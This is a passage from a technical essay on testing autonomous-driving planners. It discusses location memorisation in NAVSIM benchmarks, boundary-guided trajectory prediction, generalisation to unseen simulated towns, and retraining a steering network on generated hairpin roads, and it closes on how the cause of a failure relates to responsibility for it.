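DiffusionDrive and the Latent TransFuser map their surroundings as they plan, including roads their sensors can't see. Poh and colleagues compared these maps with the true ones, dividing the area where the predicted and true roads overlap by the total area the two cover. DiffusionDrive's original copy scored 0.66 on ground its sensors could see and 0.65 on ground they couldn't. The geographic copy scored 0.54 and 0.48, respectively. Neither planner keeps earlier images, so the accurate map of hidden ground must come largely from training drives. When the researchers stopped training the planners to draw maps, the gap in driving scores remained.

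Most of the lost points come from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% on the original benchmark to 10.6% in a new neighbourhood, while its average on the other scenes fell by only 1.4 points. Testing on the original benchmark alone would have underestimated the planner's rate of complete failure in the new neighbourhood by about half.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) reached a different conclusion about memory in *Driving on Memory*, although their main experiment also casts doubt on the benchmark. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored impressions of earlier drives at the same location. With those and the car's own speed, acceleration and driving command, it scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, against 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored impressions. So it could score almost as well without observing the traffic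 in front of it. On Bench2Drive, a set of longer simulated routes with staged traffic conflicts, the same replacement cut the score from 61.0 to 34.7.

Löwens and colleagues then asked whether ordinary, camera-based DrivoR had memorised the test locations during training. They removed every Pittsburgh scene from the training data and tested only in Pittsburgh, using NAVSIMv2, a later version of the benchmark. The score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Removing two towns from the Bench2Drive training data barely changed the score there, from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorising locations was unlikely to be the main reason for the planner's performance.

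In reply, Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment on NAVSIMv1's recorded scenes. DiffusionDrive and the Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 in Pittsburgh. But they didn't repeat it with DrivoR, the planner that Löwens and colleagues used. They also left out the part of NAVSIMv2 that tests the planner on artificial views from positions off the recorded path, and they say whether memory helps there is still an open question. It might help less, since a remembered path is a poorer guide for a car that starts somewhere else.

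The two findings are compatible if memory helps mainly on recorded scenes. DrivoR lost points in the geographic comparison, so the choice of planner probably isn't the whole explanation. The Bench2Drive result is harder to interpret because it covers only about 55 routes, and the benchmark stages so many conflicts with other vehicles that a planner's knowledge of the road may have little effect on its score.

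### A new place is not a rare layout

A place can be new to a driving system without having a rare layout, as with a T-junction in the next neighbourhood. The system may also know a rare layout well, such as a hairpin that the training car passed every morning. Poh and colleagues measured the effect of new places, and they deliberately put roundabouts, drop-off zones and large junctions in both the training and test areas, so their results don't show how much worse a planner would perform on a layout missing from its training.

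Rare but valid layouts make it harder to accept a builder's excuse that the system hadn't been trained on the layout. If unfamiliarity were enough to excuse a failure, it would also excuse a planner that left the road at an ordinary junction because no training drive had gone through it. A customer who bought the car to drive around Boston wouldn't accept that excuse, and most builders wouldn't offer it.

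One of the Las Vegas scenes is a hotel driveway with a tight left curve, which is rare in the training data. The original copies of DiffusionDrive and the Latent TransFuser, whose training drives had passed there, turned enough to follow the lane. The geographic copies, which had not trained there, both turned too little. The Latent TransFuser ran into a parked car, while DiffusionDrive cut the curve, hit nothing and still received full marks. One scene can't establish a general rule, but it illustrates how a benchmark could credit a planner with handling tight bends when it has only memorised this one.

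Every generated road is a new place for the driving system, so a tester needs a comparison to tell whether a hairpin's shape caused a failure. The simplest comparison is a set of ordinary roads from the same generator, in the same simulated field. If the car handles those roads but fails on the hairpin, the newness of the place alone can't explain the failure.

### Changing the design and keeping the data

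If a system fails only because its training data lack a certain kind of road, redesigning the system without adding such roads to the data should make little difference. Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*. They modified HPTR, a network that forecasts where nearby vehicles will go, and trained the original and modified versions on the same recorded traffic.

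HPTR receives a detailed map of the lanes, but nothing in its design forces its forecasts to follow them. The new version first runs an ordinary, hand-written program that finds the lanes a vehicle can reach from its current position. The program groups these lanes by direction and traces the outer left and right edges of each group, for up to 150 m. The network then chooses a path between the edges:

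point on the path = w × (left edge) + (1 − w) × (right edge)

where w is between 0 and 1 and can change along the road. With w = 0.5 throughout, the path runs down the middle. If the map contains a hairpin, both edges go round it, so every path the network can choose goes round it too. The network also predicts the vehicle's acceleration, and a last step turns the path into a drivable one by limiting how sharply the vehicle can turn.

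Abouelazm and colleagues tested both versions on 100 recorded scenes, after bending the roads with the three changes that Bahari and colleagues had devised. HPTR's forecasts left the road in 66% of cases. The boundary-guided version's did so in 1.0%, mostly because of small errors in smoothing the edges. Neither version had trained on bent roads, so the lack of such roads can't fully explain HPTR's failures. The map contained the necessary information, but the original design didn't require the network to use it.

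The 1.0% is less impressive as evidence of skill because the formula makes it almost impossible for a forecast to leave the road, and a forecast can stay on the road and still be wrong. The training data contained no left U-turns. On these, the new version's most probable forecast ended an average of 8.45 m from the vehicle's actual position, compared with 30.34 m for HPTR. Despite this large improvement, both versions missed every U-turn under the study's 2 m standard. On ordinary scenes, the new version missed slightly more often than HPTR, at 30% compared with 26%.

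The design also depends on an accurate map. Abouelazm and colleagues gave the predictor the edges of the bent road, as an up-to-date map of the hairpin would. If the map still showed the old straight road, the formula would confine the forecast to that road. DAVE-2 has no map, so it would have to find the road's edges before it could use this method.

How much data a learner needs depends on the assumptions it starts with, as with Geiger and colleagues' fair tests. The boundary-guided predictor starts with the assumption that vehicles stay between the edges of the road, so it doesn't need examples of every bend to learn that.

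#### Unseen towns and road types

Results from simulated towns also suggest that training methods matter. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained a driving program in two of the CARLA simulator's towns and tested it in two others, with the same weather and no other traffic. The program learns to predict what its front camera will show, then practises on imagined drives. With the standard method, it reached its destination in 5.3% of attempts in one new town and 33.4% in the other.

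Khanzada and Kwon then trained the network to also predict the general content of upcoming camera views, and penalized it for keeping features that revealed which training town it was in. Success rates rose to 36.6% and 85.6%, with the same training routes and number of training steps.

A much simpler change, randomly varying the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images, produced most of that gain, raising success to 29.5% and 80.0%. These variations add no new road shapes, so many of the original failures must have had a cause other than unfamiliar layouts, perhaps too much reliance on how the training towns looked.

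The remaining failures are hard to interpret because the program receives no map or directions. At a junction it has no information about which way the tester wants it to go, so some failures may be wrong choices of route. The test also used only six routes in each town.

A planner given a map-like view doesn't have to interpret how the road looks. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on about 35 hours of simulated driving on streets, junctions and roundabouts in Parma. Its input is an overhead picture of the drivable road, its route, other vehicles and places to stop. They report that the planner generalised reliably to motorways and to parts of the city it hadn't trained on. They credit both the input, which emphasises geometry, and the way the planner generates its controls.

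This is encouraging, but steering on a motorway is easier than on a city street. The planner was trained on roundabouts, and motorway bends are gentler, whereas the hairpin requires a tighter turn than any in training. The motorway was probably a harder test for speed, since the average in the training data was only 23 km/h.

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report in *DriveVLM-RL* that their driving program had less severe collisions than its competitors in every unseen CARLA town. During training, a model that interprets images and text rewarded the program for safe behaviour. But collision severity does not capture errors that cause no collision, such as running wide on an empty bend.

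### Training on the roads that caused the failures

The other way to find out what a failure means is to add rare roads to the training data. If the same network can drive the hairpin after seeing some examples, missing data is at least enough to explain the original failure. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2024), in *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried this with DAVE-2 in BeamNG. They trained it on 40 randomly generated roads, and it then completed all ten new random roads without leaving its lane. Because it hadn't seen those ten roads before, they give testers the comparison they need with ordinary roads.

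Their tool, DeepAtash-LR, looks for failures of a kind that the tester chooses by picking a cell in a feature map, such as roads with a certain maximum curvature and number of turns. Like DeepJanus, it alters existing roads. It favours roads that are close to the chosen cell, likely to make the car fail and different from those already found.

Simulating every candidate road would take too long, so the program fits a linear formula to its early simulations and uses it to predict how the car will do on later roads. It then simulates only the roads that it predicts will land in or next to the chosen cell. In three comparisons, an earlier version without this shortcut found no suitable failures in ten hours. With the shortcut and the better of two search methods, the program averaged between 2.0 and 7.8 suitable failures per run, depending on the target.

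Zohdinasab and colleagues added 80% of the failing roads to the original training set, trained DAVE-2 for another 20 passes and kept the remaining 20% for testing. The table shows the share of roads it completed before and after, for each pair of features used to choose the targets:

| Features of the target roads | Held-out generated roads | Ordinary roads |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum curvature and position in the lane | 0% → 75% | 100% → 99% |
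| Maximum curvature and number of turns | 0% → 57% | 100% → 93% |
| Number of turns and variation in steering | 0% → 58% | 100% → 100% |

DAVE-2 completed some of the roads after retraining, which shows that those roads were drivable and that its design didn't prevent it from driving them. The tool's validity check can't show that a road is drivable because, like DeepJanus's, it sets no minimum radius for curves. Some of the roads that still caused failures may therefore have been too tight for the car, or DAVE-2 may have needed more examples.

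Some of the gains may be limited to roads like those used in training, for the same reason that Poh and colleagues doubted the NAVSIM scores. The held-out roads came from the same searches as the new training roads, so some may have been close variants of them. The search rewards variety, but a stricter test would exclude a whole cell of the feature map from training. For example, the car could be trained on hairpins of 25 m and 35 m, then tested on a tight S-bend.

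#### Checking for new failures on ordinary roads

The small losses on ordinary roads in the table could matter a lot in normal use. Zohdinasab and colleagues found them statistically comparable with the original perfect score, but if the 93% score is accurate, the retrained car would fail much more often than the original. If one road in 1,000 were of the rare kind, the original car would fail only on that road. The retrained car would fail on it 43% of the time, and also on about 70 of the 999 ordinary roads.

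For retraining to be a net benefit, the retrained car would have to fail on fewer than about one ordinary road in 1,750, and ten ordinary roads are far too few to test that. The retrained versions steered more accurately than before on images from the ordinary roads, even in the case where driving success fell to 93%, so an engineer can't rely on image tests to catch this kind of harm.

#### Why other retraining did harm

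These gains seem to conflict with Berend's finding that retraining on out-of-distribution failures cut accuracy by more than half. Both studies kept the original examples, so the difference in results more likely comes from the new ones.

One of Berend's alterations was to change a picture's colours, and a strong enough change can remove the details that identify an object. Zohdinasab and colleagues changed the shape of the road but not its appearance. A picture of the hairpin still looks like a road, so the network can use what it has already learned about finding the lane.

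Altered pictures and new roads also differ in how they are labelled. An altered picture normally keeps its original label, even if the object has become unrecognisable, so training on it can teach the network a wrong answer. For a new road, the simulator can compute the right steering angle, so the network learns to turn sharply on a sharp bend. Zohdinasab and colleagues used BeamNG's built-in driver to label their original training images, and presumably did the same for the generated roads.

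This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparisons between different networks and different tasks. An engineer could test it by retraining the same steering network three times, once on hairpins with the correct steering angles, once on hairpins with the wrong ones, and once on ordinary roads with badly distorted colours. If the explanation is right, only the correctly labelled hairpins should help. Both the hairpins and the distorted images would count as out-of-distribution, so the engineer couldn't choose which to add on that basis alone.

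### Cause and responsibility

The bent-road experiments show why it can be a mistake to blame a failure on only the system or only its data. Bahari and colleagues reduced LaneGCN's failures by adding bent streets to its training data, while Abouelazm and colleagues nearly eliminated a similar predictor's off-road forecasts without adding any. If either change could have prevented a failure, the failure has two causes, and an engineer can choose the easier or more reliable fix.

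Engineers can fix other failures only by changing the system itself. Suppose the steering software never turns the front wheels by more than 4°. The hairpin needs about 5.1°, so the car will run wide however many hairpins the engineers add to the training data. If retraining the network brings no improvement, the cause may be a limit like this or a camera that can't see far enough round the bend.

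Finding the cause of a failure doesn't settle who is responsible for it. A maker that has declared that its car can drive hairpins is still responsible if the car fails because its training data lacked them. If one company supplied the network and another supplied the data, the cause may help them decide who pays for the repair, but the customer's claim is the same either way.

A design limit isn't always a fault either. A car whose wheels turn by at most 4° can follow any bend with a radius above about 39 m. That is enough if the car is declared only for bends with a radius of 50 m or more, but the same limit is a defect in a car sold for mountain roads.
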